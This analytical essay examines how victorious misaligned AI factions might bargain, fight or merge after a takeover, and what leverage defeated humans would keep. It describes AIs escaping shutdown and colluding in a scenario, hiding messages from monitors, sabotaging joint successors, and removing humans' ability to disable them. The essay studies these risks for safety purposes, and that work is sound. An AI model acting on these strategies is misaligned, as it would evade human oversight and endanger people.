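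That test is fragile, because a program that behaves the same way but is worded differently fails it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reviews attempts to do better. Programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate have worked only when both were written in a special logical language. In a 2013 tournament for ordinary programs, the three best entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program written by an adversary.

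Superintelligent AIs would presumably be much better at reading code, but they would also be better at writing code that misleads a reader. An AI's goals are spread through billions of numbers, not written as readable instructions. Each faction would also have to show that it ran the code it had disclosed, and that it had no secret copies running something else.

If the AIs could solve these problems, they could also merge. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that superintelligent AIs will work out how to specify their own values exactly. They could then design a successor whose values were a weighted sum of theirs and hand over all their resources to it. This would solve the commitment problem in the ten-period example. A could no longer use its growing strength against B, because neither of them would have any strength of its own.

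The weighted sum would need careful design, though. Suppose A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's has a weight of 0.4, and each unit of resources advances either goal by the same amount. The successor gets the highest score by spending everything on A's goal, so B receives nothing. If each goal benefits less and less from more resources, the successor divides them. With logarithmic returns, for example, A's goal gets 60% and B's gets 40%. Factions that wanted as much as possible of something would do better to write a fixed division of resources into the successor's goals.

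Factions that wanted to remain separate could instead build an enforcer, a new AI stronger than any of them whose only task would be to uphold their agreement. It would play the role of the sheriff in Fearon's example. Unlike a successor, it would leave the factions free to pursue their own goals with their own shares.

*A Common-Sense Case* also describes how superintelligences could cooperate without this machinery. It argues that better reasoners should come to reason more alike, so each superintelligence could predict that the others would honour a deal if it did. Kundu and colleagues found that current models do cooperate more with players they believe to be similar, but even small differences could undermine cooperation among many players.

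### What current models can do

Experiments on agreements of this kind have so far used simple games. Glass had nine strategies play one another, each written as a short document in plain English. In each round, one player read the other's document, then decided whether to share a sum equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out from the two documents what that player would do.

The winning strategy shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always taking came last, because only a player that shared with everybody would share with it. Always sharing did almost as badly and came eighth. Being readable therefore favoured players who were generous on condition that others were too. However, the payoffs meant that players lost little by sharing, since receiving one share made up for giving away about five.

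In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it, so current AIs can use the basic technique.

In both studies, the rules of the game bound the players to do what their documents or programs said. Glass's players could not publish one strategy and follow another, and no player could grow strong enough to ignore the rules. The results therefore give reason to hope that AIs could find a cooperative agreement once they could trust what they read, but they provide little evidence about whether AIs could establish that trust, or would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it.

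### Why capable AIs might still fail

Better reasoning does not remove the incentive to hide things. A faction that had secretly found a flaw in its rivals' security could not prove it without giving them a chance to fix it. Goldstein notes that AI abilities are hard to measure even when nobody is trying to hide them. AIs would probably judge each other more accurately than people could judge them, but they would also face more capable deceivers.

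The power to make binding commitments can cause a war. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, includes strategic pre-commitment in bargaining among the problems that the theory covers. Suppose two equally matched factions, A and B, could each get 40% of the total by fighting, and A irrevocably programs itself to refuse any offer below 60%. B can then do no better than accept 40%. But B can foresee this and has the same reason to commit first. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 120% and they fight, even though neither has misjudged the other's strength. An AI that can rewrite itself in milliseconds might be more exposed to this danger than a human negotiator, who can usually back down.

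Factions could try to avoid the trap by making their commitments depend on each other's, but this may not be enough. Glass points out that if two players each follow the rule "share if the other would share with me", both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule, so they still need a way to settle on sharing. Goldstein argues that AIs and people may be too different to have obvious points of agreement, such as a shared border or a ban on attacking cities. Rival AIs would have more in common, and an equal split is an obvious place to start if they are equally strong.

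Doubts about the enforcer could also prevent a deal. The factions might fail to give it the right goals, as their own developers had failed with them. Suppose a new enforcer might pursue its own goals and leave both factions with nothing. In the case where war destroys 20% of resources, they will accept the enforcer only if the chance of this is below 20%. Above that, at least one of them can expect more from war.

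The factions would also worry about sabotage. They might agree on equal shares, but if B thought there was a 30% chance that A had secretly rigged the enforcer to give B nothing, B could expect only 35% from the deal and would do better to fight. *A Common-Sense Case* concedes that each AI might try to sabotage a joint successor in this way. It still expects them to succeed, since people sometimes manage to conclude treaties, and suggests that cryptography might let them hand over their resources only if the successor had the promised values. Nobody has built such a system, and Gatlen's doubts about whether unequal AIs could verify each other's honesty apply here too.

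If no deal is reliable, the factions can still deter each other, but deterrence uses up resources. Powell compares the resources lost to deterring attacks indefinitely with those lost to trying to eliminate the threat. If mutual defence used up more than 20% of resources in every period, the factions would lose more in an armed peace than in a war.

### A settlement in outline

The AI Futures Project scenario, in which three AIs divide up space, illustrates how these pieces might fit together, but it is not evidence that a real deal would succeed.

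The scenario contains two agreements. In the earlier one, an American AI called Agent-4 faces shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and then offers to cooperate with the Chinese AI Deep-1. Both are misaligned, and each would betray the other if it could take power alone. They form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the Chinese company, and the arrangement holds because neither can win without the other.

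By December 2027, Deep-1 has become Deep-2. It and Agent-4 have enough weapons to do enormous damage but estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3, the aligned American AI, is improving quickly and will soon be too strong for them to challenge. The misaligned AIs are therefore the declining side, as B was in the ten-period example, and have reason to fight or settle soon. In the resulting deal, Elara-3 keeps Earth but accepts only a quarter of space, even though its side is stronger, because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets half of space, twice as much as Agent-4, because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

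Elara-3 might soon be able to defeat the others easily, so dependence on each other can't hold this second agreement together. The three AIs therefore design an enforcer, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. They need nearly a year to manufacture chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. Even when Consensus-1 is running, its designers are not entirely sure they have given it the right goals.

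Steven, who wrote the scenario, first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that served the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, though he says this may have been due to a lack of imagination. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the sequence is somewhat too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

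People benefit from the deal because Elara-3 bargains on their behalf. The Chinese government, which relied on Deep-2, gets no such protection and learns too late that its AI has betrayed it.

A split among victorious misaligned AIs might likewise end in a treaty instead of a war. With no Elara-3 to bargain for people, the treaty could be worse for humanity's prospects than the split. If the factions merged, people would have no rivals to play off against each other. If the factions stayed separate under an effective enforcer, each would find it much harder to defect and seek outside help, and the treaty could forbid them to arm or recruit people at all. People could exploit the division only while the factions were still negotiating or building the means to enforce a deal. The AIs in the scenario needed about a year for this, partly because they had to work through human governments. AIs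 that already owned the chip factories might need much less. Hidden weapons and sudden jumps in ability could delay a settlement, but the factions would also be most likely to fight under those conditions.

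## What people could still bargain with

While factions argued over a settlement, one of them might turn to people for help, but only if people could supply something it lacked or do damage it wanted to avoid. People's bargaining power would depend on how the AIs had won. If the takeover had relied on human workers, those workers would still be in place, but if it had come after years of automation, people might have nothing the victors wanted.

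### What a defeated population might hold

Labour is the most obvious asset, because AIs run on chips and electricity that people help to produce. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, debate when AIs will be able to maintain and multiply themselves with no people alive. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AIs running, and she thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

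Much of their disagreement is about the last few tasks. Lee expects machines to do 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, and these people would have to live all over the world. If AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. She points out that a small number of willing or coerced people could then be enough for an AI takeover. A strike would also be very hard to organise, since the AIs could replace the strikers with other people.

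In an earlier essay, Cotra argues that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could not kill everyone at that stage without dying too. AI Impacts, a research group, likewise calls murdering all humans "suicide" for an AI that relies on power plants run by people. Their dependence would protect humanity from extermination but give people little bargaining power, because the AIs could force them to work.

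Surviving infrastructure is a weaker asset than labour. People might still hold some power stations, farms or warehouses after a takeover, but a faction that wanted them could seize them. Legal ownership would not help much either. Robin Hanson, an economist whose view Mohseni discusses, hopes that people could live on income from their property under a law that all parties accept, but after a takeover AIs would enforce that law.

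Local knowledge is harder to seize. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on exactly this knowledge, and that sufficiently intelligent AIs could work out the rest by experiment. Technicians also lose their bargaining power once they have explained how to fix a machine, and the victorious AIs would have had time to get those explanations before they split.

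People could also threaten sabotage, such as cutting cables, damaging machinery or helping a rival faction find its targets. A capable AI could do these things itself, but it would still want people not to do them. Finally, an AI might care about people even if they had nothing to offer it.

### How much an AI would concede

Mohseni's model combines people's usefulness and their power to do harm into a limit on what an AI would give them. People get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the remaining 1 − *x*. If *x* is large enough to sustain people's labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability, or output per unit of resources. If *x* is smaller, the AI produces only θκ(1 − *x*), where θ is its independence.

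Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people. If bargaining fails, it keeps all the resources but loses people's contribution and suffers whatever damage they can do. Its output is then κ(θ − γ), where γ is the damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. It prefers a deal to no deal if

κ(1 − *x*) > κ(θ − γ), or *x* < 1 − θ + γ.

An AI's capability does not by itself change how much it concedes. A more powerful AI concedes less only if it has also become more independent or less vulnerable to damage, which Mohseni assumes will usually happen.

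People's welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is the productivity of resources in their hands. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. To have the same welfare now, they would need a share of 1/*s*. If technology made resources ten times as productive, that share would be 0.10.

If independence is 0.95 and people can do no damage, they can get at most 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and no deal can make them as well off as they were before AI. If they can do damage of 0.08, the limit rises to 0.13, and a deal that makes them as well off as before becomes possible.

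A second chance requires less than that. If people would lose 90% of their pre-AI welfare without a deal, any share above about 0.007 leaves them better off. If a share of 0.02 is enough to keep them working, any deal between 0.02 and 0.05 is better for both sides than no deal, even if people can't do any damage. People would have about 29% of their pre-AI welfare at 0.02 and about 62% at 0.05. Bare survival might require a much smaller share, but the AI would gain nothing by providing it if the survivors could not work.

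The AI's bargaining power determines where in this range the deal falls. Mohseni shows that an AI with complete bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. In this example, that amount is 0.02. After losing the world to AIs, people would probably be close to this low end of the range.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is more optimistic about the value of labour. An AI that was better than people at everything might still leave mundane work to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. Mohseni accepts that people could add something this way, but points out that what they add must also be worth more than what they need, since the land and energy that support a worker could support robots or data centres instead.

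### What a threat of sabotage is worth

The 0.08 in the example would be hard to maintain. If the AI's output grew tenfold and people could destroy only the same amount as before, the share they could destroy would fall to 0.008 and the limit to 0.058. People would again be unable to get the 0.10 they needed.

The AI must also believe that people would carry out the threat. *Some economics* includes a simple game in which an AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and people then choose whether to punish theft. They punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it. If sabotage would provoke a reprisal that killed most people, an AI faction might conclude that they would never attempt it, however much damage they could do.

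A faction that took people's threat to disable it seriously would have a reason to eliminate that threat. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI trying to preserve itself might end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it. Victorious AIs would already have had the chance to do this, so any remaining way to disable them would probably be one they had missed or had not yet managed to remove.

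### Competition among AIs and among people

A split might seem to give people bargaining power, because factions would have to outbid each other for human help. Mohseni models this with two or more AIs that compete to partner with people, who can work with only one of them. If people's share is *x*, the winner produces κ(1 − *x*) and the losers produce κθ. Each AI keeps raising its bid until the two amounts are equal, which happens when *x* = 1 − θ.

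In the example, competition would raise people's share from 0.02 to 0.05 and more than double their welfare. That could matter considerably to people hoping for protected autonomy. Adding a third AI, or even a tenth, would not raise their share further, because no AI would offer more than people's help was worth. If independence rose to 0.99, no AI would offer more than 0.01. That is less than people need to keep working, so no AI would bid.

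Human help could be worth more than this if it tipped the balance between almost equal factions. The result also assumes that the AIs really compete. Mohseni notes that copies of one model might bargain as a single party, and factions that had only recently separated could still do so.

People also need to be able to change sides, because in *Some economics* the threat that they will leave restrains the AI. Suppose an AI can steal everything and get 10 units this year, but only 2 in each later year because people have left. If it skims instead, they stay and it gets 6 every year. Skimming is better for the AI if it values next year's income more than half as much as this year's.

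*Some economics* predicts that an AI that could live indefinitely would be patient enough for this, but a war might change that. If the AI valued next year's income at 95% of this year's but had a 50% chance of losing the territory before then, it would effectively value that income at only 47.5% and would do better to steal. This calculation extends the paper's model, but it suggests that people near a front line could be in more danger than people under a secure ruler.

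People's one remaining option in such a case would be to produce nothing beyond their own needs until somebody paid them in advance. *Some economics* shows that this can work even if the AI deals with people only once, because it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. If the goods would be worth 10 on delivery and the AI could get 6 by ignoring people, the AI pays as long as the delay before delivery reduces the goods' value by no more than 40%. This requires that people be free to stop working. *Some economics* argues that even an AI that enslaved people would look after them to protect its future income, but a faction that expected to lose its slaves next month would have little future income to protect.

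Competition among people weakens their bargaining position. Mohseni considers several identical groups, each able to supply everything the AI needs. The AI chooses the group that asks for the least in return. If one group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can ask for slightly less and win the contract. The groups undercut each other until the chosen one gains nothing from the deal, however much the AI depends on the work.

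To avoid this, people would need to control a chokepoint, something the AI cannot get from anyone else, which they could do by forming a coalition of all the suppliers. People outside the coalition might get very little. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on. They remain better off than before AI until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92, even if it doesn't care about them. Everyone else is already worse off at an independence of 0.5, but this assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

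Mohseni does not consider a case in which AIs compete with each other and groups of people do too. Ordinary market reasoning suggests that the side with fewer competitors would do better. Two AI factions would bid against each other for the help of a single human coalition. But if each faction needed only one group of workers and there were three, the group left out would undercut the others. People scattered across several territories, perhaps without a way to communicate, would find it hard to avoid undercutting each other.

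### Whether a war could make people useful again

The calculations so far have mostly treated the AIs' independence from people as fixed, but a war between AI factions might reduce it, because each side would have good reason to attack the other's chip factories, power stations and robots. None of these models includes such a war, so any claim about its effect on people's leverage is an inference.

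If the fighting cut a faction's independence from 0.95 to 0.70, the most it would concede to people would rise from 0.05 to 0.30. They could then get the 0.10 they needed without threatening anyone. But the faction would start rebuilding, and once its independence passed 0.90 again, it would no longer have a reason to concede that much. Before then, people would have to gain something they could keep, such as control of a power station that the faction could not easily retake.

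*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to modelling this. In its model, AIs of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many of them at once. People help restore them and favour those that have treated people well. Natural selection favours whatever behaviour makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run, so some helpfulness can evolve as insurance against failures without the AIs planning for it.

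If people can tell perfectly which AIs have helped them, the fraction of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*R*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation, *c* is the fraction of normal growth that an AI gives up by helping, and *R* is the AIs' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, helpfulness disappears when *R* reaches about 0.20, long before the AIs can repair themselves as well as people can. If a war made failures four times as common, helpfulness would survive until *R* reached about 0.87.

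The model also gives reasons to doubt that war would help people for long. Because *R* is a ratio, a war that killed human engineers as fast as it destroyed repair robots would leave *R* unchanged. Biological weapons would mainly damage people's ability to do repairs, though cyberattacks might mainly damage the AIs'.

Lineages can also spend resources on their own repair capacity instead of on helping people. Selection then favours whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. More frequent failures do not change which option is favoured, but they increase how much the AIs spend on it. If self-repair already gave more protection, a war would make them spend more on it.

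Lo and Zhao simulated a growing AI population that had to share a limited amount of human help. In one simulation, where the AIs could not keep growing without people, helpful behaviour disappeared during long periods without failures but returned each time failures reduced their numbers. In the other, where they could grow on their own, failures revived helpful behaviour for a while, but eventually the AIs became so numerous that it disappeared for good. Much therefore depends on whether the victors had become self-sufficient before they split.

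AIs that had prepared to do without people might also be hard to make dependent on them again. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI planning to kill everyone would first need a robotic economy comparable in size to the whole world economy. This would include hidden data centres and robots able to survive any retaliation, and much of it would probably be underground. An economy built to withstand human attacks might not withstand attacks by another superintelligence, but it would not collapse at the first strike.

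Even a faction that did need people might not need their expertise. Lee's point about the semiconductor industry would apply here too, since few survivors would remember how to operate the factories after AIs had run them for a decade. Physical labour would be easier to offer. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, and Lee thinks this could work at least a decade before robots can cheaply replace human bodies. He hopes people would refuse. If they agreed, they would be almost interchangeable, and Mohseni's chokepoint result implies that their wages would fall to what they could get without the job.

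War might increase the value of sabotage more than that of labour. A cut power line is a minor expense in peacetime, but during an offensive it could help decide the war. If sabotage reduced a faction's chance of winning all the world's resources from 50% to 42%, the faction's expected share would fall by 0.08, the same amount that made an adequate deal possible in the earlier example. A few thousand people in the right place might manage this if the two sides were closely matched.

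Threatening sabotage might give people little bargaining power, because each faction would already be defending itself against saboteurs far more capable than any human. Precautions that stopped a rival superintelligence would probably stop people as well. A faction that still feared human sabotage could clear people out of any area it cared about, which might take fewer resources than making a deal with them.

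### Limited goals and slight care

People might not need leverage if the AIs had limited uses for resources. Mohseni accepts that an AI which can get everything it wants without taking what people have may leave them alone. An AI with the goal of keeping one data centre running for a million years might do so, but one maximising the number of solar panels would not.

An AI that needs only a small part of the world for its own purposes might leave land and energy to people in peacetime. A split would make this less likely, because the AI may want much more to defend itself against rivals. It could then use that land and energy for weapons and spare computing capacity. Factions with limited goals might treat people badly until they reach a reliable settlement with each other, and well afterward.

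Limited goals also do less to help people regain control. In an extension of Mohseni's model, people value both resources and the ability to correct the AI. Correction threatens even a limited goal, so the AI accepts it only if it cares enough about people. The AI has to care more if people are more likely to use their control to correct it.

Whether slight care for people would help them depends largely on what exactly the AI cares about. Suppose that an AI is fully independent, has complete bargaining power and gets 100 units of output from all the world's resources. Suppose also that resources in human hands are ten times as productive as they were before AI. Under Mohseni's formula, the AI must put a weight of about 0.965 on human welfare before it will restore people to their former position. The exact number depends on the units for output and welfare, but slight care clearly isn't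 enough.

Keeping people alive could require the AI to give up much less. Mohseni's welfare curve rises smoothly from zero and doesn't mark a point at which people survive, so survival needs a separate calculation. Suppose that one ten-thousandth of the world's resources would keep people alive, and that the AI values their survival at 0.5 on the model's welfare scale. If keeping them alive means giving up 0.01 units of output, the AI will do so when its weight on human welfare is above about 0.02. But if the AI becomes a hundred times as productive and its desire for output has no limit, setting aside the same resources means giving up a full unit of output, and the required weight rises to about 0.67.

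One caring faction among several might not be able to protect people for long. Mohseni considers AIs that care about people to different degrees. Each benefits when another AI provides for people, so in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The generous AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If even one AI with resources does not care at all, people's share eventually falls below any given level. People could still live well for a long time first. A war would probably shorten that time, because a faction that used resources to support people would have less for its own defence.

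## Whether rival AIs would deal with people or with each other

A faction that wanted something from people could instead make peace with its rival, so people could benefit from a split only if some faction found them a better partner than the other AIs. Small parties sometimes decide contests between large ones, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

### When a weak party is decisive

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a power index to measure each member's influence in a voting body. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the members could join a coalition. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition a majority. A member's power is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal.

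The same calculation works for military strength if the stronger coalition always wins. Suppose total strength is 100 and a coalition needs 51 to win. Two AIs have 49 each and people have 2. Nobody can win alone and any two can win together, so whoever joins second is pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a third of the power, even though either AI is almost 25 times as strong as people. If the strengths are 60, 38 and 2, the strongest AI wins alone and is pivotal in every order, so people and the other AI have no power.

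As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people are decisive only if their strength exceeds the difference in strength between the two AIs. Suppose strength can take any value, people have 2 of the 100 units, and a coalition needs just over half of the total. People are then decisive only if each AI has between 48 and 50 units. If every division of the remaining 98 units between the AIs were equally likely, this would happen in 2/98 of cases, or about 2%. If people had 0.1 units instead of 2, they would be decisive in about 0.1% of cases.

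The real odds could be better than this. A faction much weaker than its rival would probably give in without a fight, so the factions in a long conflict might be closely matched. But an AI that noticed people were about to become decisive could build enough extra weapons to prevent that.

The index also leaves out preferences. It treats every order of joining as equally likely, including the two in which the AIs form a majority before people join. If the AIs would rather deal with each other, people's real influence is smaller than a third, even with a split of 49, 49 and 2.

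### The three-way duel

Weakness can also be an advantage, because it gives the strong a reason to attack each other first. Game theorists study this with a duel in which three players take turns shooting until only one is left. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* reviews a version in which the players hit their targets with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The weakest player shoots first, and anyone may deliberately miss.

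If the weakest player killed the middle one, the perfect shot would kill it in return. It does best to fire into the air and let the other two fight. The middle player then shoots at the perfect shot, with two possible results:

- With probability 2/3 it hits. The weakest player now has the first shot in a duel with the middle player, which it wins with probability 3/7.
- With probability 1/3 it misses, and the perfect shot kills it. The weakest player gets one shot at the perfect shot, and hits with probability 1/3.

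The weakest player's chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%. The middle player survives 38% of the time and the perfect shot 22%.

People facing superintelligent AIs would be much worse shots than this. If the weakest player's accuracy is 1% and the others' is unchanged, its chance of survival falls to 1.3%. It is still safe while both rivals are alive, because they shoot at each other, but then it has to fight the winner alone and almost always loses. Shooting at the player who never misses, instead of into the air, also leaves its chance at about 1.3%.

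Even the 40% figure depends on the two strong players being unable to make a truce. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) compares three-way duels with and without binding agreements. All the players are perfect shots whose first priority is to survive and whose second is for as few others as possible to survive. Without binding agreements, somebody always shoots in every version of the game with a fixed number of rounds. With an enforceable agreement, it can be rational for all three to hold their fire in games where they act simultaneously. Whether AIs would fight each other and ignore people could therefore depend on whether they had a way to enforce their agreements.

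The strong may not even need an agreement. In a version where everybody loses if all three players pass in a row, the two better shots can hold their fire and leave the weakest to shoot at one of them. With accuracies of 80%, 90% and 100%, this can raise the perfect shot's chance of survival to about 75% and cut the weakest player's to about 8%.

### Parties the others can do without

Balance-of-power theories address a similar problem among states. The political scientists Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call an international system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. In their theory, states can combine to seize the resources of others, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources. A state is essential if at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it. When others threaten an essential state, it can offer some of them a better deal and form a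 different majority. An inessential state can't do this, so the others can eliminate it and divide its resources.

If people have a strength of 2, they are essential when two AIs have 49 each but not when the AIs have 60 and 38. People can also be inessential when no AI dominates. If three AIs have strengths of 40, 35 and 23, any two of them have a majority, so no coalition needs people. A split into more factions may therefore make people less important.

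Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, finds that inessential states may be safer than this suggests. If threatened countries can rely only on coalitions in which they are crucial partners, then only countries that belong to some minimal winning coalition, one in which every member is needed, are guaranteed not to lose resources. But if any coalition that can deter the threat is enough, the guarantee extends to the other countries too. In the example with three AIs, if the strongest tried to seize people's 2 units, the other two would have 58 units to stop it, and might do so simply to prevent a rival from growing.

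People could gain protected autonomy on this basis without negotiating with anyone. However, the three AIs could instead divide people's 2 units in proportion to their own strength. Their strengths would rise to about 40.8, 35.7 and 23.5, but their relative strength would stay the same, so none would have a strategic reason to object.

### Why the AIs might settle without people

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects powerful rivals to reach such arrangements because they can negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than with weaker parties. Each round of talks gives the participants another chance to defend their interests, so the terms gradually shift against anyone who attends fewer rounds.

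In Ruthenis's story of the tribe and the two colonial powers, the tribe offers to lead one power's enemies into a trap, and the power seriously considers it. Before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival several times about other matters and hints at the tribe's hostility when this helps it win a point. Each hint makes the rival more suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. Eventually the rival understands the tribe's plan and makes a counter-offer, which can include concessions on matters the tribe knows nothing about.

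A numerical example suggests why speed could matter so much. Factions A and B are evenly matched, there are 100 units of resources to divide, and a war would destroy 20 of them. With people's help, A would be certain to win and B would get nothing. If people asked for 5 units in return, A would end up with 75. But B can outbid people because peace would save the 20 units lost in a war, so B could offer A 80 units to keep the peace and still have 20 for itself.

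People could then offer to help B, which would get 75 units instead of 20, and A would have to improve its own offer to B. This could go on forever, because whenever the AIs share everything between them, at least one gets 50 units or less and would do better with people's help. If that AI makes a deal with people, the other can outbid them. The result depends on who can make a binding deal before the others respond. Two AIs might do this in a few seconds, while people were still discussing the previous offer.

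Distrust between the AIs would help people. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will break the peace and leave A with nothing, even an offer of all 100 units is worth only 70 to A. A would do better to ally with people, which it expects to bring 75 units. In this example, B cannot outbid people if A puts the risk of betrayal above 25%.

B could reduce that risk by letting A inspect its code, but Ruthenis doubts that people could take part in such agreements. People who could check whether an AI had the values it claimed would probably have built an aligned AI already. One faction could teach them how to check, but it would have little reason to add another party to the division of resources. It could also teach them a method that didn't work, and they might not be able to tell.

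Ruthenis adds that AIs under human supervision could hide messages to each other in ordinary text, through odd phrasing or unusual programming habits. People might ask one AI to report another's hidden messages, but the first message it found could contain a convincing argument for changing sides. After a takeover, the AIs would have no supervision to evade, and people might not know that the factions were talking.

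### Replies to Ruthenis

One commenter on the essay accused Ruthenis of attacking a strawman, arguing that the more serious hope is that some AIs will be partly aligned. Such AIs would have different goals overall but share some concern for people, which would make human interests a natural basis for a coalition. AIs with no such concern would form a rival coalition out of necessity and turn on each other if they won. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and argued that democracy gave the Allies something to unite around. The comparison is awkward because the Soviet Union was one of the Allies. Ruthenis replied that many people do hold the view the essay attacked, but accepted that it was not the best argument of its kind.

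The idea partly applies even to AIs that have taken over the world. Suppose that three AIs each devote 90% of their effort to goals the others don't share and 10% to human welfare. An agreement to protect people gives each AI something it already wants, so none needs to offer the others anything in return for accepting it. If one of the AIs had no concern for people, the others would have to offer it something in return or threaten it.

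A coalition of this kind would also need to be stronger than the AIs outside it. If the partly aligned AIs had 30 units of strength out of 98, their shared concern for people would not save anyone unless the other AIs also split. An AI could also pretend to care about people to gain allies. And AIs that had just taken power without people's agreement might have a rather distorted idea of human welfare. They might agree to keep people comfortable but never let them decide anything important, which would be a second chance only in the sense that people would survive.

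The same commenter disputed Ruthenis's account of colonial history, in which rival powers fought and local peoples took sides. Ruthenis asked how often taking sides had left those peoples better off. The commenter claimed only that their fates varied widely, partly because of the allies they chose.

Another reply drew on software engineering, where most large online services process each request separately and keep no memory of it. An AI that ran this way would not know who had sent a request, whether anyone was watching, or what it had done a moment earlier. It might assess a hospital patient's treatment and then, milliseconds later, the structure of a building, with no time to plot. The commenter admitted that this was not a complete defence but thought it would make collusion much harder. It could help while people decide how AIs run, but victorious AIs would decide that themselves and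 could give themselves as much memory and time as they liked.

A third commenter noted that leaders of developing countries sometimes study abroad and join international networks, which gives them some experience of the private diplomacy between stronger states, but doubted that this fully made up for their disadvantage. People might reduce their own disadvantage against the AIs by using simpler AI systems as advisers, if any still worked for them, but the AI factions would have a strong motive to tamper with the advice.

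### Whether the winner would keep its promise

If a faction did choose people as its partner and then won, it would have to decide whether to give them what it had promised. If two AI factions each had a strength of 49 and people had 2, people could decide which one won, but they would lose that power once the rival was gone. Unless they could still supply or damage something the winner valued, it would lose nothing by breaking its promise. Before a takeover, people might have asked a court to enforce the agreement, but the winner would now control any remaining courts.

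In one respect, though, a faction's promise to people is more believable than its promise to another AI, because it would gain less by breaking it. In the example with 100 units, A would save 5 by cheating people, whereas it might gain dozens by cheating an equal rival. It would also have less reason to worry that people would one day be strong enough to attack it. If betrayal carried a penalty of 10 units, A would keep its promise to people and might still betray B. People might therefore be able to trust AIs that could not trust each other, but only if something could impose the penalty.

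#### A surviving rival

While B is still dangerous, A has something to lose if people change sides. Suppose their defection would raise A's chance of losing 49 units by 3 percentage points. The expected loss is about 1.5 units, so A would rather give people up to that amount than let them go. After B's defeat, A would lose nothing if they defected. People might therefore do better to help the weaker side hold out than to help either side win, although this could prolong the war.

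The rivalry would also need to have no foreseeable end. Flitney and Abbott describe a duel with unlimited rounds between three players who never miss. Nobody wants to shoot first, because whoever killed one opponent would become the target of the other, so all three survive. Bossert and colleagues find that somebody shoots if the players know which round will be the last. Similarly, an AI that could predict when it would defeat its rival might stop rewarding people as soon as their help no longer affected the result.

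People could limit their losses by asking A for frequent small payments and stopping work if one didn't arrive. They would then lose at most one payment if A stopped paying. But A could still take back everything it had already paid once it no longer needed them.

#### Reputation

A might also keep its word to people to look trustworthy to other AIs. For example, A might expect its future deals with those AIs to be worth 20 units in total. If keeping a promise to people meant giving up 5 units, A would gain by keeping it only if breaking it would destroy more than a quarter of that value. If keeping it meant giving up only 0.1 units, the threshold would be 0.5%. People could therefore rely more on small promises, such as leaving them one valley, than on large ones, such as leaving them a continent.

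The other AIs might not care much about a broken promise to people. They would know that A had nothing to fear from people, so they could infer little from its behaviour about how it treated partners that could retaliate. They would have more reason to care if A had publicly tied its reputation to the promise, or if they had made similar promises to people in their own territory and wanted to keep human help. If A defeated or absorbed all its rivals, it would have no future partners to impress.

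#### Built-in commitments

A faction could instead change its own goals so that it wanted to keep the promise. It might agree to this if people refused to help on any other terms, since giving up a little permanently would be better than defeat. It would then keep the promise even if it had no rival left and no one was watching. If the factions later merged their goals, this commitment would last only if their successor inherited it.

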